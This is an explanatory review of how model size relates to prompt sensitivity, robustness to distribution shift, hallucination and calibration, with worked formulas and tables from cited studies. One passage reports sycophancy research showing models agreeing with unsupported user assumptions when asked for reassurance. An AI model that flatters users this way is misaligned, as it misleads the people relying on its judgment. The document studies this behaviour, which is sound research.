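# Robustness, prompt sensitivity and hallucination rates of small versus large language models

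## Model size and four kinds of unreliability

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from under a billion to many hundreds of billions in current models. Small models appeal mainly because they are cheap. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, puts the cost of running a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that for a model with 70 to 175 billion. Many recent small models also match the test scores of much larger models from a few years earlier.

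Those scores mostly count right answers. A user also needs to know whether rewording a question would change the answer, how well the model handles unfamiliar questions, how far to trust its confidence, and how often it makes things up. Small and large models may differ on any of these even when their scores are the same.

### What counts as small

The most basic difference between small and large models is how much memory they take up. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B at about 13.5 gigabytes and the 70-billion-parameter version at about 138 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter.

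Both of these are dense models, which use every parameter to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and routes each token to a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes both kinds. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its six dense models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, while its mixture-of-experts flagship has 235 billion but uses only 22 billion per token, because it routes each token to 8 of its 128 experts. The appropriate measure of size depends on the purpose. The active parameter count determines the computation per token, while the total determines the memory needed and probably also how much the model can store. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) treats the total as the basic limit on memorization. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick both have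 17 billion active parameters but differ in their totals.

The size of a dense model also depends somewhat on which parameters are counted. The smallest model in Pythia, a suite for studying how models change with size, nominally has 70 million parameters, but only 19 million of them lie outside the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal vectors. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) recommend counting only those 19 million for most analyses. The difference hardly matters for a model with several billion parameters.

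There is no agreed cutoff for a "small" language model. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, sets it at 3 billion parameters, and *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) uses the same figure for "tiny" models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it near 20 billion. The position paper on agentic AI defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. That cutoff will change as hardware improves. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters and would be small by all of these definitions. Because "small" and "large" are relative terms, it is worth giving the parameter count where it is known.

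Nobody outside the company knows the size of the best-known commercial models. Nikolić points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model does better because of a cleverer method, better data or larger size. Nikolić suggests estimating size from how accurately a model continues famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, but this yields only a lower bound. A product name with "mini" in it indicates only how the model ranks within one company's range.

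A model of any size can be either a base model or an instruct model. Developers create a base model by training it to predict text (Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens). When given a question, a base model may well continue with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Further training, known as post-training, turns it into an instruct model, which follows instructions and answers questions. Chatbots are instruct models. Much of the research on size uses base models, and results for one kind may not apply to the other.

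### The four properties

*Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's answers change when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. Suppose "Which city is the capital of Australia?" gets the answer Canberra, and "Name Australia's capital city" gets Sydney. The model has the fact, in some sense, but whether the user gets it depends on phrasing. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) tests for this with seven kinds of change, including one in which another model replaces a set number of words with equivalents. Far smaller changes can also affect results. *Punching Above Their Weight* cites swings in accuracy of up to 11% that depended only on whether the space after "Answer:" was in the same token as the answer letter.

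A model has *robustness to distribution shift* if it keeps most of its accuracy when its inputs really differ from those it was trained or tested on. For example, a developer might test a model on medical exam questions with four options each, and a clinic might then use it on patients' own accounts of their symptoms, with misspellings and no options to choose from. The exam score may be a poor guide to how well the model does in the clinic.

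A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. One described a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, the other two gave their own expansions, and all three were wrong. A reply of "I don't know" would have been an abstention, not a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that are hallucinations, although tests differ in which responses they count.

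*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A model's confidence can come from the probabilities it computes, or from a figure it writes out when asked (*verbalized confidence*). In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gives the example of a model that named Geoffrey Hinton, with 93% confidence, as the winner of the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, which went to Michio Sugeno. That answer is a hallucination, but one wrong answer does not prove bad calibration, which has to be measured over many answers. A well-calibrated model should still be wrong on about 7 in 100 of the answers it gives with 93% confidence.

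The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, often in steps of 0.1. For each bin $B_m$ they take the gap between the accuracy and the mean confidence, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the share of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

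Take ten answers in two groups:

| Group | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More confident | 6 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| Less confident | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. Over all ten answers, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.60, a difference of only 0.18. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute gap in each group, so the model's underconfidence in one group cannot cancel its overconfidence in the other.

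A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence figures are useful, though. If the same model had given all ten answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the figures would not help a user tell the six right answers from the four wrong ones.

### Why accuracy does not settle it

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

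| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy the two are almost level, with o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini gives nearly three times as many false answers, because it guesses where the other model mostly abstains. If a wrong answer cost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. (This is no evidence about size, since OpenAI has not published a parameter count for either.)

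Two models can also be equally accurate but differ in calibration. Rai and colleagues imagine a large model that is right 90% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, and a small replacement that is right only 70% of the time at that confidence. The two could still have the same overall accuracy, but anyone who had learned to act on a "90%" from the first model would trust the second too much.

### Separating size from everything else

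Even if a small model is less reliable than a large one, the two probably differ in many ways besides size, and most published comparisons do not separate the causes.

Differences in training data can obscure the effect of size when comparing models from different families. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, covers 29 models from nine families. Accuracy rises with size within every family, but the pattern does not hold across families. Google's Gemma-3-12B answers 39.6% of the questions correctly, while Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, with an eighth of the parameters, answers 60.8%.

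Accuracy is a less obvious confounder, but a more troublesome one for reliability because it directly affects the measures. Chhikara compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, among others, with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters from Meta and Google. On SimpleQA without answer options, GPT-4o got about 35% right and the small models about 5%. If all of them had written "90%" after every answer, GPT-4o would have an ECE of 0.55 and the small models 0.85, although none would be better than the others at judging its own answers. Accuracy can also affect measured prompt sensitivity. A model that is guessing among four options will often switch answers when the wording changes, so a model that guesses more will look more sensitive, whatever its size.

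Post-training can also differ within a model family. The two largest Qwen3 models, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, went through a four-stage process with several rounds of reinforcement learning. For the five smaller dense models and the smaller mixture-of-experts model, the developers instead used distillation, training each small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter chat models therefore differ in training recipe as well as size, so comparing their base versions is a cleaner test of the effect of size.

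The best way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models from one family that share a training recipe. Pythia comes closest to this ideal. Its eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same public data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each. The amount of data per parameter still varies, from about 4,300 tokens in the smallest model to about 25 in the largest. Pythia is also old, and even its largest model is small by current standards. Rai and colleagues therefore preferred Llama-2, whose 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions are closer to what people deploy. Meta trained each version separately, from scratch, on the same two trillion tokens.

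Such suites are scarce. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) had to train its own for Chinese, in five sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Most studies use the model families that developers have released. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) bases its claims about size on comparisons of three sizes within each family, and *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compares the smallest and largest members of each of six families. *Saying, Not Knowing* warns that developers usually publish the weights and the architecture, but not the data and computation that went into each size. Models in the same family were probably trained the same way, but this is not certain.

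Comparing models within a family doesn't control for accuracy, because the larger model nearly always scores higher. One solution is to pair a newer small model with an older, larger one that is equally accurate. In Alibaba's own tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model performs about as well as the 7-billion Qwen2.5, and the 14-billion Qwen3 about as well as the 32-billion Qwen2.5. If the smaller model in such a pair is more sensitive to wording, lower accuracy cannot be the reason. But the two models come from different generations, so their training also differs. Neither kind of comparison is enough alone, but a gap that appears in both is much harder to attribute to anything other than size.

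### Capacity or training

If small models are less reliable, the two broad explanations are capacity and training. A model with few parameters can hold only so many facts and patterns, however it is trained. Training includes the data, the post-training and the scoring that developers optimize for. Kalai and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model can be poor, which fit this division fairly well. Either no model in its family can represent a pattern, or the family can but the particular model is a bad fit. The first kind of gap would last as long as the model stays small, while developers could narrow the second without adding parameters.

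For hallucination the two can be written into one rough formula. Let $k$ be the share of questions whose answers the model has stored, and $g$ the share of the remaining questions on which it guesses. If guesses nearly always fail, the share of all questions that end in a false answer is

$$h \approx (1-k)\,g$$

Suppose a large model has stored 60% of the answers and a small one 20%, and both guess on 80% of the rest. They give false answers to 32% and 64% of the questions. Training the small model to guess half as often lowers its rate to 32%, the same as the large model's, without teaching it any new facts. Capacity mostly affects $k$, the share of answers stored, and training mostly affects $g$, the rate of guessing on the rest, though training data also affects which facts a model can store. OpenAI argues that abstaining when it lacks an answer can be *easier* for a small model, because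 a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence.

The explanations predict different things:

| Comparison | If capacity is the cause | If training is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several sizes, one recipe | Reliability falls with each step down in size | Little steady trend, once accuracy is equal |
| One size, different developers | Similar reliability | Large differences |
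| One size, successive generations | Gains slow down and stop at a floor | Gains continue as recipes improve |
| Small and large models of equal accuracy | The small model still does worse | Either may do better, depending on its recipe |
| The needed facts are in the prompt | The gap on factual questions shrinks | The gap remains if the small model has not learned to stick to the text |

Few results will fit neatly into one category, and the effect of model size may differ between the four properties. Storing facts takes parameters, but it is less clear why a model should need many of them to give the same answer to two wordings of a question.

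The third row also needs careful interpretation because better training helps large models too. A small model can become more reliable every year without narrowing the gap. Falling error rates at a fixed size would show that training matters, but showing that the gap is closing would also require measuring large models from the same years.

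## How the wording of a prompt changes the answer

With the same parameters, a model can answer "Canberra" to one wording of a question about Australia's capital and "Sydney" to another, because the wording changes the probabilities it computes for the two cities. How often rewording changes the answer depends on how far it shifts these probabilities and how close they were to begin with.

### From a small shift to a different answer

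A model converts each token in a prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through layers that each revise them. The final vector for the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. Changing the wording of a prompt changes the vectors, and therefore the probabilities.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* gives a bound on the difference. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors for two wordings at some layer, $\Delta h$ the difference between them, and $\pi(y)$ the probability of an answer $y$. Then, approximately,

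$$\bigl|\Delta \log \pi(y)\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\bigr\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

The left side is the shift in the answer's log-probability. On the right, the gradient term measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the vector moves, and $\|\Delta h\|$ measures how far the rewording moves the vector. The bound is first-order, meaning it treats the model as linear near $h_0$, so it becomes less reliable as the two vectors move apart.

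In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the vectors for the original and reworded prompts grows from close to zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. An image classifier that the paper uses for comparison instead draws pictures of the same class closer together for much of its depth. The gradient shrinks in the later layers of the language models, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the bound rises through the layers in all 11 models. Typing errors usually move the vector further than stray spaces and punctuation do, probably because they break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Swapping words for synonyms moves it least. None of the 11 models has more than 4 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether large models behave differently.

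To check that the distance matters, the researchers replaced the vector for one wording with the vector for another partway through the model, then let the computation continue. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B, the average shift in the right answer's log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. Some fall is almost inevitable, since a model that continues from the same vector will compute a similar output. The experiment confirms that the shift passes through these vectors, but it doesn't explain why the model separates the two wordings.

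The bound covers one answer at a time. Whether a user gets a different answer depends on the gap, or margin, between the top two. Call the leading answer $a$ and the runner-up $b$:

$$m = \log \pi(a) - \log \pi(b)$$

Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-probabilities of the model's most likely and second most likely answers, and let $m = a - b$ be the margin between them. A rewording changes the answer when it raises $b$ relative to $a$ by more than $m$. If rewording can move each log-probability by at most $\beta$, the margin can shrink by at most $2\beta$, so the answer stays the same whenever $m > 2\beta$.

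For example, suppose the gradient has length 0.01 for both answers and the rewording moves the vector by 50. Then $\beta$ is 0.5, and the margin can shrink by at most 1. Now suppose the rewording in fact reduces A's lead over B by 0.5 on two different questions:

| | Wide margin | Narrow margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of A and B, first wording | 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.40 and 0.32 |
| Margin | 2.89 | 0.22 |
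| Probability of A and B, second wording | 0.87 and 0.08 | 0.31 and 0.41 |
| A's lead after rewording | 2.39 | −0.28 |
| Answer | Still A | Changes to B |

A shift of 0.5 is small compared with the average of 2.49 in Qwen1.5-4B, which makes the right answer about 12 times more or less likely. But shifts this large don't mean that the model often changed its answer. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", the next token will probably be a letter. Without that cue, the model may start a sentence instead, and the letters A to D will all lose probability together, which can leave the margins between them unchanged. The paper has some evidence that templates (the fixed text around a question) affect all the letters together in this way. In nine of its 11 models, the template accounts for more of the variation in the model's raw scores than the question does.

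### Why a less accurate model flips more often

Margins also link prompt sensitivity to accuracy. Suppose a model answers a four-option question and gives its top answer a probability of 0.90. The runner-up can have at most 0.10, so the margin is at least $\log(0.90/0.10)$, or about 2.2. If the top answer has a probability of only 0.40, the other three share 0.60, so the strongest of them has at least 0.20 and the margin is at most $\log(0.40/0.20)$, or about 0.7. So if confidence roughly matches accuracy, a model that is right 90% of the time will have mostly wide margins, and one that is right 40% of the time will have mostly narrow ones.

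A simple simulation illustrates how a model's accuracy affects how often rewording flips its answers between right and wrong. Suppose the right answer's lead over its strongest rival follows a bell curve across questions, with a standard deviation of 2, and a rewording raises or lowers each lead by 0.5 with equal chance. A model with 90% accuracy then flips on about 4% of questions, and a model with 50% accuracy on about 10%. The shifts are equally large in both models, but the less accurate one flips more often because more of its leads are close to zero.

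A small model may change its answers more often than a large one when a prompt is reworded simply because it is less accurate. But a consistent model isn't necessarily accurate. A model that always picks option C never changes its answer, and it is right on about a quarter of four-option questions. An overconfident model can also give the same wrong answer each time.

### What the measures pick up

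Researchers measure prompt sensitivity in several ways, and the results can disagree. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right under each of two wordings, but only 40 right under both. Its accuracy is the same for each wording, but it gets 20 questions right only under the first and 20 only under the second, so 40 of its answers have changed.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
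| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Accuracy under the best and the worst wording | Changes on single questions that cancel out |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of each wording's accuracy from the mean | Changes on single questions that cancel out |
| PromptSensiScore | Share of pairs of wordings where one answer is right and the other wrong | Changes from one wrong answer to another |
| Output consistency | Share of questions with the same answer under every wording | How close the other answers came to winning |
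| Log-probability change | Probability of a given response under two wordings | Whether the answer itself changes |

Spread also tends to grow with the number of wordings a researcher tries, because each one is another chance to find an extreme result. PromptSensiScore depends on accuracy. For example, 12 wordings make 66 pairs. If a model answers a question correctly under 11 of the wordings, its results differ in 11 pairs and it scores 0.17 on that question. If it answers correctly under six, its results differ in 36 pairs and it scores 0.55, the highest possible score with 12 wordings. This measure therefore rates a model as most sensitive on the questions it gets right half the time.

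### Changes inside the model

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of model sizes in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference. They study how words in a question jointly contribute to the right answer, and whether these contributions persist when the formatting around the question changes.

Their starting point is $v$, the log-odds that a model gives to the right answer. They hide words by replacing them with a placeholder, and record $v$ for every possible set of visible words. The joint contribution of a set of words $S$, which they call an interaction, is

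$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

where $v(S')$ is the score when only the words in $S'$ are visible. For a pair of words, this is the score with both visible, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Qin and colleagues use the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose the score for "beginner" is 0 with neither word visible, 0.2 with "green", 0.1 with "hand" and 2.0 with both. The interaction is then 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7, which is what the pair contributes beyond its separate words. They also compute a version for sets in which any one word is enough. A question with $n$ words has $2^n$ interactions of each type, but only a few matter, and the study keeps those with at least about a tenth of the strength of the largest.

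Their metric compares each interaction under two templates, $I_S$ and $\hat I_S$, after rescaling:

$$\frac{|I_S - \hat I_S|}{\bigl(|I_S| + |\hat I_S|\bigr)/2}$$

They average this over the important interactions, then over pairs of templates and over questions. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction changes sign. One of their examples is a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the word "Answers" above the options changes to capitals, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changes, from 0.62 to 0.61, which scores about 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" falls from 0.52 to −0.06, which scores the maximum of 2, and the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one.

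The study tests 50 open models, half of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, on the multiple-choice tests ARC, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects. Its five templates differ only in capital letters, doubled colons, and whether the options appear as "A." or "A)". Scores on ARC range from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the steadiest model is closer to the maximum than to zero. These scores make the models seem less stable than they are because the metric is relative. A weak interaction that moves from just above zero to just below it scores 2, the same as a complete reversal of a strong one.

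Qin and colleagues identify four factors that lower the score. One is model size:

| Series | Score by number of parameters |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2, base | 7B: 1.716; 13B: 1.628; 70B: 1.507 |
| Llama-2, chat | 7B: 1.691; 13B: 1.541; 70B: 1.433 |
| Qwen2, instruct | 0.5B: 1.669; 1.5B: 1.477; 7B: 1.368; 72B: 1.304 |
| Qwen2.5, instruct | 0.5B: 1.684; 1.5B: 1.676; 3B: 1.606; 7B: 1.565; 14B: 1.454; 32B: 1.430; 72B: 1.268 |
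| Qwen3, instruct | 0.6B: 1.668; 1.7B: 1.639; 4B: 1.484; 8B: 1.499; 14B: 1.425; 32B: 1.406 |
| OLMo-2, instruct | 1B: 1.739; 7B: 1.629; 13B: 1.631; 32B: 1.623 |

Larger models are clearly steadier in the Llama-2, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 series, but there are exceptions elsewhere. OLMo-2 improves up to 7 billion parameters and then stays flat up to 32 billion, and in the older OLMo series the 1-billion base model (1.632) is steadier than the 7-billion one (1.699). Size also predicts steadiness poorly across families. Qwen2-7B-Instruct is steadier than every other model in the study, including Llama-2-70B and newer Qwen models of about its size, except the two with 72 billion parameters.

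Post-training also affects prompt sensitivity. Llama-3-8B scores 1.655 as a base model and 1.473 as an instruct model, a larger drop than the one between Llama-2's 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat models. The instruct model scores lower in almost all the pairs of base and instruct models. Qin and colleagues suggest that instruct models have learned what a template is for and can respond mainly to the question.

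Dense models are generally steadier than mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, is less steady as an instruct model than the dense Qwen3-4B (1.580 versus 1.484, where lower is steadier), despite storing seven times as many parameters. The researchers' explanation is that a change in formatting may send the same word to different experts. The number of active parameters also seems to matter, since Mistral's mixture-of-experts base model, which uses 13 billion, is steadier than the company's dense 7-billion base model.

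The remaining factor, which the user controls, is the number of worked examples in the prompt. Adding one example substantially reduces sensitivity in all the models Qin and colleagues tested, and further examples help less in most of them. An example shows the model which form of answer the user wants, so the formatting no longer has to convey it.

All four factors mainly affect simple interactions, those involving up to a third of the words. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words are the least stable, and they are hardly any more stable in larger models. If that is right, size should help most on questions where a few words determine the answer, and least where the answer depends on many words in combination.

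However, the formula may explain part of this result. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one among ten words combines 1,024. If each score has a small independent error, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of scores, so it is 16 times larger for ten words than for two. Complex interactions would then look unstable even if the model processed them the same way as simple ones.

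The metric also captures changes inside the model that users may never notice. When a change of template altered the answer, about half of the important interactions had reversed their sign. But even when the answer stayed the same, most of them were unstable, meaning that they had reversed, more than doubled or fallen by more than half. This is unsurprising given the margin argument, because when the margin is wide, the interactions can change a lot without changing the answer. Qin and colleagues regard this instability as hidden unreliability. Models with higher scores tend to give less consistent answers, so the metric is relevant to users, but a score of 1.4 cannot be converted into a rate of changed answers.

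### How much comes from the scoring

Poor scoring can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In log-likelihood scoring, the tester computes the probability of each answer option and counts the most likely one as the model's choice, without letting the model write a reply. This can go wrong if the prompt's wording would lead the model to answer in another form, such as a full sentence. Testers who do let the model write often search the reply for a fixed pattern, and mark a correct answer wrong if it has an unexpected format.

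Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring accounts for much of the sensitivity reported in earlier research. They gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 templates per test, and had another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 with the judge.

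The scoring method also affected how the models ranked. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under each template and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order every time. The correlation was 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the model judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, software that recognizes when two expressions are mathematically equal produced rankings as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

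A judge can add variation of its own. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own ARC-Challenge answers, their standard deviation was 0.020, against 0.005 when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded them. Human graders provide a useful check here. Hua and colleagues sampled 50 questions from each test, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had people mark them:

| Test | Model | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
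| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

These figures suggest that templates can change many individual answers, although Hua and colleagues take them as evidence that templates have little effect. On GPQA Diamond, almost half the questions went from right to wrong, or the reverse, under at least one template. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly moved, one question in seven changed at least once. Average accuracy can therefore stay stable while individual answers change, which matters to someone who asks a question only once. The true rate of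 change may be higher, because the table counts a switch between two wrong answers as no change. The figures are rough, however, since with only 50 questions the margin of error on the 52% is about 14 percentage points either way.

Gemma-2's drop from 86% on school science to 52% on graduate-level science fits the margin argument if the harder questions leave the model with narrow margins more often. The same model's steadiness seems to depend heavily on question difficulty, so comparing sensitivity figures from different tests is risky.

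The study provides little evidence about the effect of model size because it includes no large flagship model. Its four open models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and its three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are cheaper versions of undisclosed size. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, standard deviations on ARC-Challenge range from 0.005 to 0.011 for the open models and from 0.004 to 0.005 for the commercial ones. The commercial models are also more accurate (94% to 96%, compared with 83% to 90%), and that could explain such a small difference in standard deviation.

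The criticism of scoring partly applies to the research on what happens inside models. Both *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* and the interaction study use the probability of the right answer's token, much as log-likelihood scoring does. The interaction study is probably less affected, because all five of its templates label the options A to D and end with some form of "Answer:". Qin and colleagues also found the same four factors when they repeated their comparisons on open-ended requests, mainly with Llama-2 models, using paraphrases and changes of word order.

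### Whether size is enough

Earlier research gave reason to doubt that larger models would solve the problem. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capitals, separators and spacing in prompts for 53 tasks. The largest spread in accuracy between formats was 76 percentage points, with Llama-2-13B. The median spread across models and tasks was 7.5 points, with only ten formats tested per task. Large spreads remained in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, after instruction tuning, and with more examples in the prompt. Formatting could also change which model size scored higher. In 14% of cases where either the 13-billion or the 70-billion model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format.

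There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Sclar and colleagues scored most of their results by the probabilities of the valid answers, the kind of method that inflated Gemma-2's figure. Their alternative, checking whether the output began with the expected answer, is also rigid and gave even larger spreads. The 76-point figure is also the worst case from a large search.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *POSIX*, which measures how the log-probability of a response changes when a prompt with the same intent replaces the original. They found that adding parameters or instruction tuning did not necessarily make a model less sensitive, but adding even one example to the prompt almost always did. The interaction study also found that examples help, but it found more benefit from size and tuning. Sclar and colleagues' claim that larger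 models still had the problem and Qin and colleagues' finding that larger models usually have less of it can both be true. Qin's exceptions also fit the *POSIX* finding that adding parameters does not necessarily reduce sensitivity.

Among models that also take images and video, the greater prompt sensitivity of some commercial flagships may reflect how closely they follow instructions, not a disadvantage of size. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten such models on multiple-choice questions with 61 types of prompt, and found GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro more sensitive than the open models, which had between 1 and 38 billion parameters. Many of the prompts do more than change the wording. One tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details, and another suggests that option A has a 25% chance of being correct. A model that follows instructions well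 should respond to prompts like these, and Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute the greater sensitivity to closer attention to instructions.

To save money, the commercial models were tested on only 100 of the videos in one benchmark, while the open models answered all 4,000 questions. One changed answer moves accuracy by a full point for the commercial models and by 0.025 points for the open ones, so chance alone would make the commercial models look more variable on that benchmark.

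Within a single family, their results do favor larger models, but almost all of the benefit came between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On MMStar, a single-image test, the 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 got 50.0% right with the simplest prompt but averaged 43.6% across all the prompts, excluding the extremes. The 8-billion version fell from 62.5% to 61.6%, and the 38-billion version from 68.5% to 67.2%.

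Models' answers also change when users reveal what they want to hear. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. They presented the same situations to nine open models in eight ways, for instance with a plea for reassurance or an instruction to judge independently, and measured how often the models' verdicts differed. These additions do more than reword the prompt, because they tell the model something new about the user while leaving the situation unchanged. On a sample of statements containing unsupported assumptions, asking for reassurance raised the rate of agreement by 22 percentage points, and asking for independent judgment lowered it by 20.

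The largest of the nine models, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive on average. Sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.3-70B was the only model above that range, so the evidence for a benefit at large sizes comes from one model. Huang and colleagues warn against reading the pattern as cause and effect. Their score also shares a weakness with other consistency measures, because a model that flatters everybody gets zero, the best possible score.

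None of these studies includes a flagship model from 2026. The largest dense models in the interaction study have 72 billion parameters and date from 2024, and the commercial flagships in *Promptception* are also from 2024. It is an open question whether today's largest models are much steadier than today's small ones.

Indirect evidence suggests that much of the size trend in prompt sensitivity comes from larger models being more accurate, and that better training can achieve a similar effect without adding parameters. The interaction study includes the instruct versions of two pairs of Qwen models whose base versions performed about equally well in Alibaba's tests, despite their different sizes. In the smaller pair, Qwen3-4B was steadier than Qwen2.5-7B, with a score of 1.484 against 1.565 (lower is steadier). The larger pair was practically tied, at 1.425 for Qwen3-14B and 1.430 for Qwen2.5-32B.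 If having fewer parameters were the main cause of prompt sensitivity, the smaller model should have done worse in both pairs. The comparison is rough, because the instruct versions may not be equally accurate and the two generations were trained differently.

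## When the questions differ from familiar ones

A model can answer every wording of a familiar question the same way and still do badly on unfamiliar questions. Most questions that users ask aren't in any test, so a test score is useful only if it predicts how well the model answers new ones.

The mildest change is a new question of a known type. A model that does well on a published set of school arithmetic problems should do about as well on a new set that other people have written to the same standard. An existing question can also be altered, for example by changing the numbers, misspelling a few words, or adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. Typing errors, like rewording, keep the meaning, but they can produce text unlike most of the model's training data. Questions can also come from a new domain, such as medical papers instead of Wikipedia articles.

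### Effective robustness

Less accurate models tend to lose more points when the questions change, and small models are usually less accurate to begin with. Taking this into account requires a prediction of how much a model with a given accuracy should lose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, made such predictions for image classifiers. They tested 204 models on a standard set of photographs and on several sets that differed from it. They then fitted a line through the results of the ordinary models, and defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

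$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta(\text{acc}_1)$ is the accuracy the line predicts on the shifted test. A model on the line scores zero, and a model above it keeps more of its accuracy than expected.

The fit is better when the line relates log-odds instead of percentages. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong one, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9. If the line has a slope of one on this scale, the shift cuts every model's odds by the same proportion. Suppose it cuts them by a third:

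| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Original odds | 1.5 | 9 |
| Odds after the shift | 1 | 6 |
| Predicted accuracy after the shift | 50% | 85.7% |
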